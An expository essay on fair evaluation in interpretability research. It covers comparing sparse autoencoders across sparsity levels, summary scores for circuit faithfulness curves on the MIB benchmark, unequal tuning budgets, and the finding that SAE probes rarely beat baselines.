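The gain is now about 0.014, less than half of what the paper reported. Interpolating on the ordinary L0 scale would give 0.0175, which overstates the gain because the old curve flattens as L0 rises, so a straight line between two of its points runs below it. The old method would need an L0 of about 121 to reach 0.83, so the new one reaches it with 18% fewer active latents.

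Training the old method at an L0 of 100 is better than interpolating. This is easy for a TopK SAE. It is harder for designs with a sparsity penalty, and Karvonen and colleagues could not always hit their target L0 with them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) solves this with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches the target.

### Curves that cross

Even an exact match at one L0 shows nothing about the others. Suppose another new design has these scores:

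| L0 | Old method | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 160 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

An author who tested only at an L0 of 40 could honestly report a gain of 0.04, and one who tested only at 160 would report a loss of 0.03. The whole table supports the claim that, between an L0 of 40 and 160, the new design reconstructs better below about 80 and worse above it. It doesn't support a claim that either method is better overall, or any claim about an L0 of 20 or 320.

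Different users care about different halves of the range. Someone who reads the active latents by hand will want few of them, while someone who runs the language model on the reconstruction will care more about accuracy.

### What SAEBench found across sparsity levels

The ranking of real SAE designs also changes with L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs across seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, and scored them on eight metrics. The results below are for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, and some did not hold for a smaller model.

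Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (whose penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents) and the original ReLU design. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences became small, and only p-annealing and ReLU remained clearly behind.

Matryoshka came fifth of seven designs on reconstruction but was best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. Chanin later found SCR and TPP unreliable, and sparse probing is weak evidence because all the designs scored similarly on it. The main evidence for Matryoshka is now its results on RAVEL and absorption.

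The way Matryoshka SAEs are trained makes this pattern plausible. The first few latents in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so does each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. This encourages the SAE to keep a latent for a general concept such as "mammal" instead of splitting it among specific animals, but the extra requirements make the full reconstruction less accurate. Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka, so its lead on that metric was largest with the largest dictionaries.

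Matryoshka's lead also depended on sparsity. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs, and ReLU SAEs, which were the worst at reconstruction, scored best on sparse probing with one latent.

Sparsity affects each metric differently. Lowering L0 often improves the automated interpretability score, while raising it improves reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduces absorption. Sparse probing sometimes works best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a new design to train several SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines, and to check that the design improves the frontier on the relevant metric. For a single general-purpose SAE, they suggest an L0 of 50 to 150.

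They chose the L0 range of 20 to 200 because earlier work had found the most interpretable latents there. Covering at least this range is sensible, but some metrics peak outside it. RAVEL scores were highest at L0 values above 400, so a comparison that stops at 200 would miss any point near that peak where the curves cross.

### When better reconstruction comes from worse features

Comparing SAEs across a range of L0 values makes the comparison of reconstruction fair, but the SAE that reconstructs better may still have learned the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that this happens when L0 is too low, and that plots of sparsity against reconstruction are therefore not a sound way to evaluate SAEs.

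A small calculation shows why. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and have strength 1, B is active on 80% of the inputs where A is active, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs A perfectly when A occurs alone, but when both occur it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. Its average error on inputs with A is therefore 0.8. If the A latent instead points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when A occurs alone. Its average error is 0.1, an eighth of the first SAE's, even though its latent mixes two features.

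Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They first made artificial data from five features, with two active on average. They initialized an SAE with the correct feature directions but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from those directions. Each latent took on a bit of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative amount of any feature that tended not to.

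They then used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and every one of its latents was a mixture of features. An SAE built by hand from the true features, with the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would look much worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. They also prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the training error, so gradient descent will move away from it. SAEs with too high an L0 also mixed features, but many of their latents were still correct.

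Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and scored them on over 100 sparse probing tasks. Scores peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the peak marks the right L0, then an SAE can reconstruct better by mixing features over much of the range that papers usually compare. The peak is indirect evidence, though, since probing can also improve with L0 for other reasons, such as having more active latents to choose from.

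They also offer a check that needs no labels, the average similarity between pairs of dictionary directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here h is the number of latents and d denotes their directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so mixing raises the average. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at exactly the true L0. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best one.

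Karvonen and colleagues call the reconstruction curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, it isn't necessary at low L0, because a perfect dictionary would score badly on it. But their example compares a trained SAE with one built by hand. Reviewers have to choose between trained SAEs, and reconstruction might still rank those correctly.

*SynthSAEBench* tests this on data with known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left unexplained, had the best explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, despite poor explained variance. When the researchers put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, explained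 variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while recovery got worse. This suggests that Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps between features to improve the fit.

Korznikov and colleagues had found a closer match between reconstruction and recovery on the same dataset, where Matryoshka came last on both at an L0 of 20. Latents that never activate may explain part of the conflict, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame them for Matryoshka's weaker results at low L0. Reconstruction seems most trustworthy when the SAEs have similar designs, and least trustworthy when one of them has a more flexible encoder or a different training objective.

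### Turning a curve into one number

Authors often want a single number for an abstract or a leaderboard. There are several ways to reduce a trade-off curve to one number, and when two methods' curves cross, the choice of score can change which method ranks higher.

The area under the curve, divided by its width, is the average score over the range. For the two crossing curves above, averaging over L0 on the ordinary scale gives 0.807 for the old method and 0.803 for the new design. Averaging over the logarithm of L0 gives 0.798 and 0.800, so the new design scores higher. The ordinary scale gives the range from 80 to 160 twice the weight of the range from 40 to 80, while the logarithmic scale weights them equally. Neither scale is the correct one, and an author who has seen both results can pick the one that favors their method.

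Hypervolume measures how much of the plot a method's results dominate, up to a worst acceptable L0 that the tester chooses. It needs no interpolation and works with more than two measures. If every result of one method is dominated by a result of another, the dominated method never scores higher. But when the curves cross, the winner depends on the limit. With a worst L0 of 200, the new design scores 128.0 and the old method 127.6. With a limit of 300, the new design scores 210.0 and the old method 212.6, because raising the limit adds area only at the high-L0 end, where the old method does better.

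A weighted sum and a harmonic mean both combine two scores from the same test. RAVEL uses the simplest weighted sum, a plain average. An edit that does nothing would score 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for preserving the others, which averages 0.5. An edit that scores 0.60 and 0.38 does something useful but averages only 0.49. The harmonic mean reverses the order:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.38}{0.60 + 0.38} \approx 0.47, \qquad \frac{2 \times 0 \times 1}{0 + 1} = 0$$

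Weighted sums can also keep a balanced method from ranking first, whatever the weights. Suppose three methods score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, but with weights that sum to 1, one of the first two always gets at least 0.5, while the balanced method gets 0.4. A harmonic mean would rank the balanced method first, which is appropriate if a zero on either score makes a method useless. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of a feature's occurrences that the latent catches. In *SynthSAEBench*, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so neither number alone would be a fair basis for choosing an SAE.

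Another option is to set a minimum on one measure and compare methods on the other. SAEBench does this in its unlearning test, which suppresses latents to make a model forget dangerous biology. The test tries 16 settings for each SAE, keeps those with accuracy above 0.99 on unrelated questions, and reports the lowest accuracy that any of them reaches on the biology questions. The result is easy to understand, but an SAE that just misses the minimum gets no credit for how much it removed.

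### Circuits and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The same choices arise for circuits, where the trade-off is between faithfulness and size. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores circuit discovery methods over a range of sizes, so the result doesn't depend on where each author stopped adding components.

One of their tasks gives the model the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary. The tester leaves the circuit running normally and replaces the signals everywhere else with those from a similar prompt that has a different answer. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other prompt's answer. Faithfulness is then

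$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help the model do a task. Others wanted to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt. They therefore define two scores, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit may include:

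$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 increases CPR, but it also increases CMD as much as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0. To estimate both areas, the tester measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% and joins the points with straight lines.

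The two scores can favour different methods. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B on simple multiple-choice questions about colours.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of neurons, with integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The neuron method had the best CPR of the methods tested on this task and model, and edge attribution patching had the best CMD. However, CPR and CMD were measured on different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build the CPR circuits from the components with the highest scores, and the CMD circuits from those with the largest scores regardless of sign. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the second rule can select too many connections with negative scores and make the circuit less faithful. Some of the disagreement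 may come from how the tester built the circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which different entries again stood out on each score. An entry that discarded connections with unstable effects had especially strong CMD scores, and an ensemble that averaged the scores of four methods had the strongest CPR. The two entries share only three combinations of task and model, though, and the split is less clear on those. The first entry leads on CMD by just 0.01 on two of them, and the ensemble is better on both scores on the third.

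*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, with two faithfulness curves for the same task and model. The early curve shows the behaviour being recovered from the smallest circuits onward. The late curve stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then rises above 1. CPR scores the late curve higher, by 1.01 to 0.94, and CMD also ranks it very slightly ahead. The paper proposes a circuit recognition score, which averages over the logarithm of circuit size and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. This scores the early curve higher, by 0.76 to 0.59.

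They object that CPR and CMD give the step from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%. The benchmark's ten sizes make this worse. The range from 20% to 100% accounts for 80% of the score but depends on only three measurements, one of which is taken on the full model and always equals 1. Sizes up to 1%, the most useful for finding a circuit small enough to study, account for 1% of the score.

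Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced the new score together with a new discovery method, JuntaLearner. On the benchmark, a rival method, Matryoshka Attribution, does better than JuntaLearner on their score for faithfulness and on CPR, which makes it less likely that they chose the score to favour their own method. JuntaLearner does better on CMD. Summed over twelve combinations of task and model, 1 − CMD is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, whose circuits often overshoot the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries of each curve.

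No summary can help if faithfulness is misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and finds that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score can behave worse on new prompts. Which circuit looks better can also depend on how the tester replaces the signals outside the circuit. As with reconstruction in SAEs, fixing the size removes one unfair advantage but doesn't make the score valid.

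### Whether a field needs a single score

Mueller and colleagues want researchers to be able to say which methods tend to be best regardless of the application. They argue that authors have often chosen their own tests for new methods, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is progressing. A public score with a hidden test set takes that choice away from authors. It can also rank two methods when neither is better on every metric. If eight metrics were unrelated, one method would beat another on all eight in only 1 of 256 comparisons, so nearly every method would be on the frontier.

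Karvonen and colleagues reject a combined score for SAEBench. Its metrics differ in scale and noise, and users want different things from an SAE, so any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The problems later found with SCR and TPP strengthen their case, because readers can ignore two of eight separate scores but couldn't remove them from a published average. *Query Circuits* (2025) also favours frontiers for circuits. It modifies the quantity inside the CMD integral so that higher is better, then compares methods across circuit sizes instead of combining the results into one number.

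The way a leaderboard averages results can change which method ranks first. The MIB circuit leaderboard gives each method a plain average over tasks and models, and a second average taken after a sigmoid function maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one method has CPR values of 3.2 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another has 1.5 on both. The first method wins on the plain average, 1.75 to 1.50, but the second wins after the sigmoid, 0.82 to 0.77. Some methods are also too slow to run on the larger models, so their averages cover fewer tasks and models, and readers have to filter the table to compare methods fairly.

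The two positions mostly concern different kinds of averaging, so they disagree less than they seem to. Integrating one curve over circuit size combines results that share a unit, and the only choices are the range, the scale and the treatment of overshoot. Averaging interpretability with reconstruction requires deciding how much of one to give up for the other, and users will differ on that. Mueller and colleagues integrate each curve but don't combine the resulting scores, CPR and CMD, which their leaderboard ranks on separate tabs. A single score is reasonable evidence for a new method if its developers fixed those choices before seeing the results and publish the curve alongside the score.

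## Strong baselines and equal tuning effort

Authors who fix the score and the range of the curve in advance can still tune one method more than another. They may spend months tuning their own and then run the baseline once, with the settings from its original paper. If both methods improve with tuning, the one tuned more will tend to score better.

### How much tuning alone can add

A configuration is one choice of settings, such as a learning rate, a layer and a penalty. The tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher tries for a method before reporting the best result. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how the best result grows with this budget. Suppose a researcher picks configurations at random, and let F(v) be the chance that one of them scores v or less. The best of n configurations scores v or less only if all n do:

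$$P(V_n^* \le v) = F(v)^n$$

The expected best score is the average of this new distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \int v \, dF(v)^n$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ + c_n σ, where c_n depends only on n. The table uses σ = 0.01 AUC. AUC, a common score for probes, is the chance that the probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

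| Configurations tried | c_n | Expected gain over a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

An author who tries 20 configurations of a new method and one of the rival will report a gain of about 0.019 on average, even when the two methods are equally good. The first few configurations matter most, so an author who tried 100 configurations of the new method and can't do the same for the rival can still remove most of the unfairness by trying 20.

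Part of this gain may be real. If some configurations are better than others, the tuned method will keep its advantage on new data, but the rival would have gained as much from the same tuning. If the scores differ only by chance, the advantage will disappear on new data. If each source accounts for half of the variance, about half of the 0.019 would remain. The calculation also treats the rival's single run as a random draw, but published default settings are often better than a random draw because somebody has already tuned them.

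Methods whose scores vary more between configurations gain more from tuning, so the winner can depend on how many configurations are tried. Dodge and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment, trying 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had the higher expected score when fewer than 10 configurations were tried. A convolutional neural network did better with larger budgets, and its best configuration reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for the best logistic regression.

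A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning that method more would not change the result. If the other method wins, its larger budget may be the only reason. Dodge and colleagues point out that equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. People who know a method well can search a narrow range of good settings, and a single configuration may take much more compute to run for one method than for another.

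Authors can estimate the expected best score for every budget from the trials they have already run. Dodge and colleagues sort the B observed scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_B) and compute

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_j \left[ \left(\tfrac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{j-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

Suppose five configurations score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84. For a budget of two, the formula gives 0.828. But if we list the ten possible pairs and take the better score in each, the average is 0.830. The formula comes out low because it can draw the same configuration twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that it is biased downward in general and propose averaging over sets of different configurations instead:

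$$\sum_{j=n}^{B} v_j \, \binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{B}{n}$$

The bias can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 trials, the average estimate was higher for the worse classifier at budgets of 20 to 25. They also found that 95% confidence intervals made by resampling 50 observed trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20. Researchers should therefore try many more configurations than the largest budget they make claims about.

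### SAE probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on SAE latents detect concepts better than probes trained directly on a model's activations. The researchers documented the work unusually well, including their own mistakes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. The probes read the activations of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

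An SAE probe was a logistic regression on k latents, chosen as in SAEBench's sparse probing test. Kantamneni and colleagues used k values of 16 and 128, and three public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Against these they set five baseline methods that used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after reducing the activations to their main dimensions
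- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each, or 50 configurations per dataset.

Their design, which they call the "Quiver of Arrows", imitates a practitioner who has several methods available and picks the one that does best on validation data, a set of examples held back for making such choices. Let T(M) be the test AUC of the method in the set M with the highest validation AUC. With baselines B and SAE probes S, the value of having SAE probes is

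$$\Delta = T(B \cup S) - T(B)$$

The gain in test AUC from adding SAE probes to the available methods can be negative. Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner who chooses by validation AUC will pick the SAE probe and lose 0.01 in test AUC.

With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, since an SAE loses some information when it encodes the activations. They hoped that SAE probes would help when the training data were poor, because a few meaningful latents might then be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the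 labels. They also tested probes on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. The core results were the same on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Kantamneni and colleagues favoured the baselines by using the layer where the baselines did best. They favoured the SAE probes by choosing SAEs partly on test scores, which they admit is a slight leak. When several methods had the same validation score, they picked an SAE probe. Ties were common with very few training examples, and this rule may have replaced a good baseline with a worse SAE probe, so those results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than baselines in direct comparisons.

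### A gain from pooling, and a better baseline

An earlier Anthropic report, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), was more favourable to SAE probes. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful questions about bioweapons. On artificially generated prompts, SAE probes did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better. They described the work as preliminary and raw activations as a strong baseline.

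Their SAE probes did best when they used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. A probe that reads only the last token can miss a dangerous phrase in the middle. Kantamneni and colleagues added pooling to their own experiment in three steps:

| SAE probes read | Baselines read | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
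| Last token or all tokens, max-pooled | Last token or all tokens, pooled by attention | 8.7% |

The second row looks like a large improvement, but only the SAE probes could read the whole text. In the third row the baselines could do so too, and more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared. The attention probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes its score from the activations x_t at each token:

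$$s = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector v determines what the probe looks for, and q determines how much weight each token gets.

Bricken and colleagues had also let their baseline use every token, by max-pooling each entry of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this works poorly because single entries of an activation vector are unlikely to be meaningful. Suppose a concept corresponds to the first entry minus the second. One text has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the concept has strength 2 at the first token. Another text has (3, 3) and (1, 1), and neither token shows the concept. Max-pooling gives (3, 3) for both texts, so no probe on the pooled activations can distinguish them. Max-pooling works well for a latent that responds to the difference, because the latent's maximum would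 be 2 in the first text and 0 in the second. An attention probe on the raw activations can also distinguish the texts, by giving most of the weight to the first token in the first text. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention pooling for both kinds of probe but did not try it.

The paper's text mentions 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The drop from the second row to the third is therefore a difference of five datasets. On 21 of the 46, logistic regression on the last token already had an AUC of at least 0.99, so other methods had almost no room to beat it.

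On a hate speech dataset in the table, the last-token baseline had an AUC of 0.722, the max-pooled SAE probe with 128 latents had 0.788, and the attention probe had 0.812. On a dataset about types of disease, the SAE probe scored highest, with 0.686 against 0.618 for the last-token baseline and 0.655 for the attention probe. The averages over all 46 datasets are about 0.934 for the last-token baseline, 0.924 for the SAE probe and 0.940 for the attention probe. The SAE probe was slightly worse on average than the simplest baseline, even though it won on several datasets.

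This could explain the small advantage in the Anthropic report, but so could the choice of data. Bricken and colleagues tested one task, and it may have been one of the few on which SAE probes do better. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the data. The SAE probe in the report had a larger advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the raw probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often did worse than raw probes on changed texts. Their best latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones. Bricken and colleagues had trained their SAE on extra biology texts, which may have given it latents better suited to the task.

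Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had also reported that SAE probes beat baselines, but they pooled the latents while their baselines read only the last token. The pooling may explain this result too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that this paper also differs from Kantamneni and colleagues' in other ways, and that only an experiment with the same model, data, latents and classifier could isolate the cause. For example, Gallifant and colleagues converted each latent to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, and it made their SAE probes worse.

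### Picking winners on test data

Kantamneni and Engels had at first reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting after a two-week research sprint that SAE probes were competitive. They later added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative". In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets because the two had taken the highest test score of any method for each dataset. When they chose the method by its validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the wins were probably chance.

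Adding another method can raise the highest test score by chance but can never lower it. Suppose a baseline and six SAE probes are all equally good, and their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the seven will beat the baseline by 0.014 on average. If the researcher instead chooses among them using separate validation data, the average gain on the test set will be zero, which is correct. Real probes scored on the same test set have correlated chance errors, so the false gain would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever side had more entries.

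Another early success was finding flaws in datasets. One task was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. An SAE latent that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. They thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Neel Nanda, the senior author, then suggested running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of other text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens, which were mostly punctuation too.

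The same thing happened with a grammar dataset in which many labels seemed wrong. Both an SAE latent and the baseline picked out ungrammatical sentences that the dataset listed as grammatical. The latent was much more accurate than the baseline on the mislabelled sentences. But their overall accuracy on the corrected labels was about the same, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

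Subhash and Josh still found the SAE much easier to use for this work, because public websites already offer descriptions of its latents. That may be a real advantage, but it is one of time and convenience. Researchers could test it by giving people a fixed amount of time to use each method and counting the flaws they find.

### Objections to the contest

A commenter on the retrospective objected that Kantamneni and colleagues had used one layer for all tasks. A model may represent a concept with a few clear features at layer 10 but only indirectly at layer 20. At layer 20, a baseline can still combine thousands of weak signals, while an SAE probe is limited to its 16 or 128 latents. The commenter proposed letting every method choose among several layers. Someone replied that using a single layer does favour the baselines somewhat, but that they expected changing it to make little difference.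 In principle, a simple fix would be to let the practitioner in the Quiver of Arrows choose the layer on validation data along with everything else.

The same commenter doubted that even an ideal SAE, with one latent for each feature the model uses, would beat the baselines in this comparison. The model may have no feature for some of the questions, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another. Other questions may depend on more features than the probe is allowed to use. An SAE could therefore describe the model perfectly and still do worse than a baseline that fits whatever predicts the labels.

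Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, writing that the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. A reply to the comment also accepted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only to discover unknown features. But it added that an SAE that captures the model's own concepts but misses the ones people ask about is less useful in practice.

Artificial data can separate these explanations, because researchers know which features exist and can test for exactly those. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common true features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. An ideal SAE would have a latent for each of these features, so a mismatch between features and questions can't explain the gap, and current SAEs evidently have faults of their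 own. The mismatch may still add to the gap in real language models, where nobody knows the true features.

So far, there is little evidence that newer SAEs will close the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats other SAEs on the sparse probing test in SAEBench, but its gain on the 113 datasets was only marginal. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also got a negative result when they used SAE probes to detect harmful requests.

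Someone could still find a better way to build SAE probes, since Kantamneni and colleagues tried only one kind of classifier on SAE latents, compared with five on raw activations. They argue that any further work on SAE probes should come with equal work on the baselines.

### Neurons and SAE latents in circuits

Circuit researchers have mostly assumed that single neurons are poor building blocks and that SAE latents allow much smaller circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong values for the neurons and a weak method for ranking them.

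Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP. It expands a token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix that returns it to the original length. The entries of the long vector are the neurons. Earlier work had used the entries of the block's output instead of the neurons. Each output entry is a weighted sum of all the neurons, so a behaviour that depends on a few neurons is spread over many output entries.

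Arora and colleagues tested both on a standard grammar task with Llama-3.1-8B. The model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to prefer "have" to "has". The task has four sentence patterns. For each one they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the components and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measured faithfulness. They also measured completeness, which shows how much of the behaviour is left when the circuit itself is removed:

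$$\frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The symbols mean the same as in MIB's formula for faithfulness. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

Circuits made of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, though the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. Arora and colleagues had first ranked components with Integrated Gradients, using ten points between the activations for the singular and the plural sentence. They then tried RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multiplications for the given input and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap to the SAE circuits closed.

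They used RelP for both neurons and SAEs, so the neurons did not gain an advantage from a better ranking method. RelP helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs slightly and did not help those trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. On two sizes of Gemma-2, neurons again needed far smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAEs, including SAEs with a larger dictionary.

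However, Arora and colleagues put most of their tuning effort into the neurons. They looked for the best place to read the neurons and the best way to rank them, but used existing public SAEs. A supporter of SAEs could fairly ask for a comparison with SAEs tuned for circuits. The main test also covers only one grammar rule.

Circuits of equal size may not be equally easy to understand. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results show that researchers can't assume SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include a comparison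 with neurons, which takes little extra work because the neurons need no training.

Their own evidence for RelP has a tuning problem. They state that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB, the circuit benchmark, but they report only its best-performing variant and do not say how many they tried. They took the older methods' scores from the benchmark's paper. Even so, on Llama-3.1 RelP has an average CMD (lower is better) of 0.084 over five tasks, while the much older edge attribution patching has 0.080. Both round to 0.08 in the results table.

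### What a paper should disclose

Papers have often left out the details readers need to spot unequal tuning effort. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers that reported experiments at EMNLP 2018, a language processing conference. Of these, 74% gave the settings of the best configuration, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the search ranges.

A comparison of interpretability methods should state four things for each method, including the baselines. The table lists them for two of the comparisons above.

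| What to disclose | SAE probes and baselines (Kantamneni and colleagues) | RelP on MIB (Arora and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | Ten settings per probing method; three SAEs with two values of k | Number of RelP variants not given |
| Search ranges | Listed for every baseline | Same settings as the older methods |
| Data used for selection | Validation data for the probes; test data for the choice of layer and SAEs | Not stated for the choice of variant |
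| Who ran the baselines | The authors, on the same activations | The benchmark's authors |

The count of trials should include informal ones, since 20 attempts over several months raise the expected best score as much as 20 attempts in one night. Authors should report the best setting found along with the ranges searched, because if that setting lies at the edge of its range, a wider search might have improved the method further. They should also state which data they used to choose the layer, the SAE and the metric, because each of these choices is a selection even if nobody thinks of it as tuning.

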